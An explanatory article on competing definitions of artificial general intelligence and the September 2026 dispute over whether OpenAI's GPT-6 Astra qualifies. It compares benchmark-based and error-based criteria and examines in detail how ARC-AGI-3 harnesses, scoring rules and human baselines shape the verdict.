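# Defining artificial general intelligence: why benchmark scores and errors lead to opposite verdicts

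## What is in dispute when people disagree about whether AGI exists?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system with broad, human-level cognitive ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task, such as playing chess. Several companies, including OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, say AGI is their goal. Researchers disagree about how broad the ability has to be and which humans to compare it with, so people who have watched the same system at work can disagree about whether it qualifies. In September 2026, they disagreed publicly about the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra.

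### The statements of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended that day's press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was more tentative about when, looking back in a few years, AGI would seem to have been created: "I think it might be about this model". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, drawing on The Verge, also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there".

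Reporters asked Brockman whether this was an official declaration. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, he answered that AGI is not a sharply bounded, mathematically measurable threshold. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, quotes him calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI, although Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed the claim to the company. Given the published record, it is safer to attribute it to Brockman, OpenAI's president.

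A few days earlier, by contrast, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term". He was speaking on the *Sources* podcast, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on Sunday 6 September, congratulating OpenAI on Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. The Crusoe head had called the city "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

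Huang had made a similar claim in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, remarked at the time that no one could agree on what that meant. Huang did offer a criterion then, the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post did not mention it.

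The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined both claims on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) finds that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The Next Web, however, says that Brockman was using an OpenAI phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans". If so, he had a definition in mind, but he did not tell reporters how to check whether Astra met it.

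Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, emeritus professor at New York University and one of the best-known critics of current AI, objected on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model "pretty impressive" and described as "great" its results on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests that OpenAI had featured in its launch. He denied that the results were "proof of AGI", said the key question was how robust the new ability would turn out to be, and called his own take very tentative. Three days later he responded more sharply to Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). Expansión reports that Marcus also argued that Astra falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has proved it is AGI.

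Forrester, a consultancy, criticised Huang for leaving AGI undefined and Marcus for asking too much, and concluded that AGI had arrived in a barely competent form.

The argument continued after the launch. After OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers still disputed whether Astra's test results show general intelligence at all.

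### Where the term comes from

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and he and his colleagues used it to mean a machine with the full range of human intelligence. Over the following decades, people came to apply the phrase to chess programs, spam filters and much else. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts how some researchers, unhappy with this, set out in 2001 to write a book about the original ambition and could not agree on a title. They rejected "real" artificial intelligence, and "synthetic intelligence" satisfied nobody. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, then suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the group settled on that name in 2002. Legg and Ben Goertzel did the most to popularise it, and a series of workshops from 2006 spread it among researchers.

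The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term "artificial general intelligence" before them, in a 1997 paper on automated military production and the risks of new technology. Hardly anyone had noticed when, around 2005, he joined an online discussion and said the term was his.

Legg's group used the term AGI to distinguish one research aim from the many narrow programs already called AI. They did not need a pass mark for this, because no system at the time came close. The term has since spread well beyond its first users. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped.

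### Definition, test and verdict

The September dispute mixes three questions that are easier to judge separately: what "AGI" means (the definition), what evidence would show that a system fits the definition (the test), and whether a particular system, such as Astra, passes the test (the verdict).

Brockman has described how a definition and a test can differ. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he recalled reading the 1950 paper in which the mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think. According to Brockman, Turing found "intelligent" too vague to work with and replaced it with a procedure in which a machine is called intelligent if a person cannot tell it from another human in conversation. The interviewer suggested that what AGI is must then still be unsettled, and Brockman agreed.

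People can run Turing's test without first agreeing on what "intelligence" means. But someone who thinks intelligence takes more than passing for human in conversation can accept the result and still deny that the machine is intelligent.

The table shows what five of the people quoted in September gave under each heading. Three of them have not been introduced yet. Toby Walsh is chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, and Rebecca Johnson works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney. Both spoke to *Information Age*, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Basil Halperin is an economist at the University of Virginia.

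| Speaker, with date of statement or report | Definition | Test | Verdict on Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, 3 September | None given, or "generally smarter than humans" (accounts differ) | None named | Yes, in his personal view | AGI Society; The Next Web |
| Huang, 6 September | None given | None named | Yes | The Next Web |
| Walsh, 7 September | Matching all human cognitive capabilities | No single test exists, and probably none ever will | Sceptical | Information Age |
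| Johnson, 7 September | None stable enough to use | None stable enough to use | Not established | Information Age |
| Halperin, 9 September | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | None named | "Absolutely" not | Roytburg |

Brockman and Halperin give opposite verdicts, but it is hard to say whether they disagree about Astra itself. Halperin judged it by the standard of a well-educated adult. If Brockman was using a looser standard, both could be right about Astra and differ only about what "AGI" means. Walsh and Halperin both doubt the claim, but Walsh's standard, read literally, is much harder to meet, because no single adult has every cognitive ability found among humans. A future system could therefore meet Halperin's standard and still fail Walsh's.

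Johnson objected to how AGI is defined. In response to the phrase "generally smarter than humans", she asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also criticized the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", because what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. Better results from Astra could change Halperin's mind, but they could not change hers until someone had specified what the results were supposed to measure.

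A tester can also stand by a result without saying whether the system is AGI. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI, published Astra's results, it called them meaningful progress and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

Choosing a test for AGI often settles part of the definition without anyone saying so. The AGI Society finds no generally accepted empirical test and lists many proposals. Turing's test uses only typed conversation, so a machine can pass it without a body. Another test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Choosing between these two tests therefore means deciding whether AGI needs a body, or at least control of one.

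### The words used for measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. ARC-AGI-3, the version that Astra took, places a system in a small game-like world it has not seen before and gives it no instructions. The system has to work out the rules and how to win by trial and error.

To take such a test, an AI model needs software, called a harness, that passes it each task, keeps its notes and carries out the actions it chooses. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. Its standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move, so that models from different companies compete on the same terms. The other keeps that reasoning from one move to the next. Astra's scores in the two harnesses were far apart, so a score is incomplete unless the harness is reported with it.

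The reference group is the set of people with whom a system is compared. Johnson asks for one with the question "Which humans?" Median adults, well-educated adults and working professionals are all plausible answers, but they set very different standards for AGI.

A human baseline is how well members of a reference group performed on the same tasks as an AI system. For example, ARC Prize had people play its games and recorded how many moves they needed. The term "human-level" can be based on such a measurement or on none at all, and readers often cannot tell which. Even a careful baseline describes only how the people tested performed under the test conditions.

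### Judging by scores and judging by errors

Most arguments about whether a given system is AGI rely on one of two rules. A benchmark-based criterion counts a system as AGI if its scores on chosen tasks reach a set level. An error-based criterion rules a system out if it makes mistakes of a certain kind, or makes them too often.

Learner drivers in many countries are judged by both rules. A candidate passes the written test if she gets enough answers right, whichever ones she gets wrong, but she fails the road test if she drives through a red light, however well she drove before that. The same candidate can easily pass the first test and fail the second.

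Both rules are recognisable in the reasoning of people quoted in September, though nobody stated either in full. On launch day Brockman posted that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated", meaning that there was almost no room left to score higher. Johnson objected that the publicity around Astra "moves far too quickly" from particular tests to talk of an AGI era. According to Blick, Brockman also argued from the system's range, saying that one system now solves hard scientific problems and does ordinary office work, through the same screens and menus that people use.

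Walsh reasoned from errors. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", but he reported no such failure. His prediction also leaves open how many failures would be enough to rule out AGI, and whether it matters that adults fail at some trivial things too.

The weekend after the launch, Halperin asked an older model, GPT-5.6, to transfer some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. The model finished the task, he told Roytburg, but only with him "babysitting it for three hours". The episode is not evidence against Astra, which did not do the work, but it shows how far the two rules can diverge on a single task. A benchmark that checked only whether the playlists had arrived would have given the model full marks, while Halperin counted the hours of supervision, which a competent assistant would hardly have needed.

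## What do the main definitions of AGI require?

Some researchers treat intelligence as a quantity that any animal, person or machine can have more or less of, but do not say how much a machine needs to be an AGI. Others call a machine an AGI once it does as well as people do.

### Success in many environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to define machine intelligence mathematically. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced well-known expert definitions of human intelligence to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

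An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the player does best by always guessing one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who learns will notice and change the guess.

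The formula adds up an agent's success over every environment in a very large set:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- μ (mu) is a single environment. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
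- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.
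- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so Legg and Hutter had to choose weights. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On average, these weights reward an agent that follows the principle. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes their definition as a conscientious effort but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for it. This objection matters because different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different things.

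Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every program shorter than the best one found so far, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Hutter therefore offered the formula as a definition of intelligence and left a practical test for later.

They could still rank some agents by reasoning about the formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude learning program scores higher because it makes some progress almost everywhere. The program records what followed each of its actions and repeats whatever worked best, except one time in ten, when it acts at random.

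For Legg and Hutter, intelligence lies in choosing the action most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, so even a fatal mistake can be the intelligent choice. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins a note for each "yes". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have settled on "yes", but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot a player who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "no" and survive.

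Legg and Hutter's scale sets no threshold for AGI. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward and that no computer can run. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would fall on the scale, and suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs. Because nobody has placed humans on the scale, it cannot be used to determine whether a system is "human-level".

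### Efficiency at learning

An agent can score well on that scale because it learns quickly or because its makers built useful knowledge into it, and the formula does not separate the two. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles and a Google researcher at the time, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a measure of intelligence must separate them, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

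A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. But a chess program may owe its strength to the intelligence of its programmers. Skill at chess is therefore much weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". For each task, his formula comes down to:

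$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

He then weights each task by how much skill at it is worth and averages over all the tasks in the scope.

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with. Experience is the new, relevant information it receives during training. If a quick learner masters a game in ten rounds, another ninety rounds add nothing to its experience, but all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

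Generalization difficulty measures how much the simplest solution that worked in training must change to work in the test. Suppose a learner sees two numbers, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the test then presents −0.1 and the right label is "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. When the simplest training solution already works in the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Chollet distinguishes high skill from high intelligence, so a system that knows how to do a task before training begins gets very little credit for it.

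Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, uses program lengths that nobody can compute exactly. He proposed the first version of ARC as a test people could run. Its puzzles assume only knowledge that people may be born with, such as the idea that objects do not vanish.

Anyone applying the formula has to choose the tasks, weight them and set the level of skill that counts as solving each one, a threshold that Chollet calls subjective. He defines skill as an average over many runs but notes that one could use the median or the minimum instead. One disastrous run in a thousand would barely change the average, but it would determine the minimum.

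Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, describes efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but raises doubts about whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

### Comparison with people

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Chollet's definition, this one depends only on results, so a system that had memorised how to do every job in the economy would qualify.

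The wording is ambiguous. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. The definition makes no exception for physical work, so plumbing and nursing count too.

Fletcher and Khan also describe a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that would settle what "most" means. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. Under this test, employers would decide how many errors to allow, probably more for a copywriter than for a pharmacist.

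OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* contains the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", which Brockman reportedly used at Astra's launch. The phrase leaves out the requirements about autonomy and work.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate systems on how well they perform and on how general they are. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the performance levels, which start from "No AI" at level 0:

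- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Level 2, "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, meaning as good as or better than half of them.
- Level 3, "Expert": at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", which a later version of the paper renames "Exceptional": at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than every human.

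A system can be narrow or general at any of these levels. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. ChatGPT qualified as "Emerging AGI" in 2023, so by this scheme AGI has existed for years, though only at the lowest level.

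Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) lists their autonomy levels as tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. Morris and colleagues also judge a system by what it could do, even if no one has deployed it. A very capable system that people use only as a tool could therefore count as AGI under their definition but fall short of OpenAI's "highly autonomous".

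The percentiles in the levels mean little until someone chooses the tasks and tests people on them. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure human skill for the comparison.

Google DeepMind has since tried to fill some of these gaps. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris and Legg, divide cognition into ten faculties, among them perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving people and machines the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the share of people the machine outperforms in each faculty. They would also change the reference group from skilled adults to a representative sample of adults with at least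 an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma.

Burnell and colleagues report a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses but do not say which profile amounts to AGI. They think a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions.

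*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. The economist Basil Halperin applied this standard to Astra in September 2026.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

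Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills and specialised professional know-how out of their definition. They also do not expect one system to have the combined knowledge of all educated people. An AGI by their definition might therefore be unable to do many jobs, while an AGI by OpenAI's might lack some ability that most educated adults have but few employers pay for.

### Reliability

In 2023, Legg wrote on X that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks". Gary Marcus thought this required too little. He replied on his blog by repeating a definition he had proposed about eighteen months earlier, which describes an intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

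Marcus defended the demand for reliability by comparing AGI to a calculator. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody wants a calculator that is merely better at it than the average person, because a calculator is supposed to be right every time. Similarly, he argued, an AGI should do what people ask when it can, and recognize and decline what it cannot do.

This argument implies a higher standard of reliability than Marcus's definition sets. An AI with reliability "comparable to" a human's could make as many mistakes as a human, and a calculator that did so would be useless. The words "or beyond" allow greater reliability but don't require it. Marcus also doesn't say which humans he means, although he clearly expects more than an untrained person can manage.

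Emphasizing reliability affects how one judges a system that succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Burnell and colleagues warn that AI systems can produce "wildly different results" when they repeat a task, and they list this as a source of measurement uncertainty. For Marcus, such inconsistency would itself be a reason to deny that the system is an AGI.

### The six definitions compared

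| Definition | Reference group | Range of tasks | Learning or present skill | Autonomy | Permitted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | None | All computable environments with limited total reward, weighted towards simple ones | Both, since quick learners collect more reward | No separate requirement, but the agent chooses every action | No limit; errors count only through lost reward |
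| Chollet | Humans, for human-like intelligence | Whatever scope the tester chooses | Learning | No separate requirement | Depends on the skill threshold the tester sets |
| OpenAI's Charter | "Humans", with no further detail | Most economically valuable work | Present skill | "Highly autonomous" | No limit given |
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults; unskilled humans at level 1 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Present skill, including skill at learning | Separate scale | No limit given |
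| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Mostly present skill; storing new memories is one of the ten | No separate requirement | No overall limit; avoiding invented answers is part of memory retrieval |
| Marcus | "Human intelligence", with no further detail | General, including unfamiliar situations | Both | No separate requirement | Comparable to human errors or fewer; no rate given |

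Only Marcus includes reliability in his definition, but he sets no numerical threshold for it. Hendrycks and colleagues penalise one kind of error, invented answers. With the other definitions, the tester has to decide how much errors matter.

People who accept the same definition can therefore test for AGI in ways that give opposite results. A translation system might write more accurately and fluently than nine out of ten professional translators but leave out the word "not" once every few hundred pages. It would reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults if judges averaged grades for whole documents, but it might come near the bottom if they ranked translators by how rarely each one reverses the meaning of a sentence. Both methods compare the system with skilled adults, and neither the levels of Morris and colleagues nor OpenAI's word "outperform" specifies which to use. A publisher of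 travel guides might say that the system outperforms human translators, but a publisher of medical leaflets might disagree.

### One system under six definitions

Suppose a system writes reports, contracts and analyses better than most professionals but retains nothing between conversations. It also fails one in twenty routine tasks, such as copying figures between forms, and nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

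Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, this system is not an AGI because a well-educated adult can store new memories and the system cannot. That alone keeps its score below 100%, however well it writes. The routine failures may lower the score further.

Marcus would probably also reject it, mainly because of the routine failures. People who copy figures for a living presumably make mistakes less than one time in twenty, although one would have to measure their error rate. The poor memory would also matter to him if it made the system forget a standing instruction.

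Under Morris and colleagues' scheme, the system could well count as an AGI. Its writing is above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it at least "Competent" at written tasks. It is a "Competent AGI" if the tester decides that those tasks cover a wide enough range, but it may count only as narrow if the tester insists that a newly learned skill should last until the following week. Its need to be reminded every Monday what it is working on would affect its autonomy rating, which is separate. In Burnell and colleagues' proposed profile, it would almost certainly fall below the human median on memory, which they would report as a significant weakness.

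The answer under OpenAI's Charter is unclear because it depends on how much of the economy's valuable work is writing, and on whether a system that needs weekly reminders is "highly autonomous".

Chollet would want to know how much training had gone into the system before crediting it for its writing. The missing memory might not count against it, because he kept his formula simple by assuming that a system starts each new task with a blank state. He noted that one could extend the formula to cover lifelong learning. The system succeeds at routine tasks 95% of the time, so its failures count against it if the tester sets the threshold at 99%, but not at 90%.

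The system has a score on Legg and Hutter's scale, but nobody can calculate it, and it would not determine whether the system is an AGI. The system would lose some reward wherever last week's events matter, and a little more through its random failures.

If developers gave the system a lasting memory without reducing its error rate, it could in principle score 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and still be too unreliable for Marcus. Nearly eliminating its errors instead would remove Marcus's main objection, but without a lasting memory the system would still score below 100%. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he has endorsed two definitions that could lead to different verdicts on the same machine.

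## How does a benchmark result become a verdict on general intelligence?

To judge whether a model is AGI, testers have to choose tasks, connect the model to them, score its answers, compare the scores with people's, combine the scores and decide how high a result is enough. Each choice can change the verdict, even if the model stays the same. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a good example because ARC Prize published its scoring formula, results from human players and Astra's scores in both harnesses.

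### Choosing the tasks

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation left words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go" out of its benchmark to test how players learn, not what they already know. This follows from the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

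OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so someone who accepts that definition would choose other tasks. An EconoTimes article from October 2026 notes that OpenAI's launch announcement gave no Astra score for GDPval, which tests such work across 44 occupations. OpenAI instead highlighted a score from a test designed around someone else's definition of AGI.

A broad set of tests can also lead to a different assessment of a model than a single test does. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. At launch, Astra scored the same on this index as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Astra scored far higher than earlier OpenAI models.

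### Choosing the harness

ARC Prize's standard harness lets Astra carry notes through a game but not the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and also condenses long conversations to fit in the model's working space. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results on 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. "Reasoning effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

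| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's worst result with the Provider Adapter is 34 points higher than its best with the standard harness. With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly affects its score.

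Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, as TNW noted in correcting its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score roughly tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. In OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six levels of cd82, one of the public games. No leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level.

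François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of this complaint. According to The Decoder, he allows general-purpose settings that every customer can use and "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3." He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

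Chollet's condition excludes harnesses that contain strategies for these particular games. ARC Prize had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with such a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. Much of the credit for the 97.1% score belongs to the people who built the harness.

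The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, but there is a good case for using the Provider Adapter to compare a model with people. ARC Prize did not make its human players forget their reasoning after every move, and a person who had to rely on short notes would probably play worse too. However, the claim of human-level performance then applies to Astra together with its memory software, and anyone using the model without that software should not expect the same results.

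### Counting actions

ARC Prize does not simply count how many games a system wins. It compares the number of actions the system needs on each level with the number a typical successful person needed. The score for a level is:

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system that finishes a level in very few actions can score at most 115%, so that one lucky shortcut does not distort the result.

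Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. A system cannot make up for unfinished levels by being fast on the others. If it completes only the first four, its score for the game is at most 10/15, or about 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A system that completes every level with twice the human number of actions would score 100% if testers counted completed levels and 50% if they used the ratio of human actions to system actions. ARC Prize squares that ratio, so the system scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a penalty on exploration, because every attempt a system makes to learn the rules counts against its score.

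ARC Prize chose this method because it regards efficient learning as the essence of intelligence, and a system that tries every option until something works has not learned efficiently. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many.

The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a system can reason for an hour before pressing a key without losing points. The score also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. By cost, Astra was roughly 25 times less efficient than people, although most of the payment to people was for their time. The foundation's definition requires an AGI to learn "as efficiently as a human can", and the verdict on Astra depends partly on whether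 efficiency is measured in actions or dollars.

### Choosing the human baseline

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the gap: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." A reader could easily conclude that an ordinary person wins every game.

The foundation had tested several hundred members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. It kept a game if at least two of them completed every level. "100%" therefore means that some people could solve each game, and is only weak evidence of how often people succeed.

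ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives detailed results for the 25 public games. Its table adds up to 342 attempts and 145 complete solutions, a success rate of 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of twelve solved another, sp80. Astra's scores come from the private games, which are harder for both people and AI.

The human figure in the scoring formula also leaves out players who failed. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the players who completed it. On a hard level, this median comes from a small group.

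*VISTA* (2026) scores another collection of games, AI GameStore, differently. It sets 100 at the median score of everyone who played a game, including those who did badly. On sp80, the median player completed only two of six levels. That player would score at most 14% under ARC Prize's formula, but 100 under the AI GameStore rule.

A forum user, momom2, accused ARC Prize of designing its metric to guarantee high human scores and punish anything lower. The slogan deserves this criticism because it presents the best evidence of what people can do as if it were an average. The criticism is less fair to the benchmark itself, since ARC Prize published the two-person rule and the data others need to check it.

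The 42% may also understate people's ability. The median failed attempt lasted about six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before the staff asked them to finish. They received $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so it often made sense to abandon a hard game and try another.

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median one, partly because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. It estimated that this change and a higher cap on level scores would raise overall scores by about half a percentage point. But leading models were then scoring below 1%, and the baseline matters more for a model that finishes most levels. If the second-best player needs 20 actions on a level and the median player needs 30, a model that also needs 30 scores 44% against the old baseline and 100% against the new one.

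Whether Astra matched human performance depends on which people are used as the baseline. If the baseline is all adults who try the games, Astra probably passed it even in the standard harness, since 62.7% is more than most players could score on many of these games. If the baseline is people who succeed, Astra matched it only with the Provider Adapter.

### Using people as judges

Some tests, most famously Turing's, rely on people's judgement instead of an answer key. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a version of Turing's test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025).

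Students and people recruited online served as judges. Each judge held two typed conversations at the same time, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes decided which was the person. A judge guessing at random would pick the machine half the time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person.

That result depended on the instructions Jones and Bergen gave the model. They had told it to play a shy young adult who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they left out this role, judges chose the model as the human only 36% of the time. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both cases, but it passed only when it was given the role.

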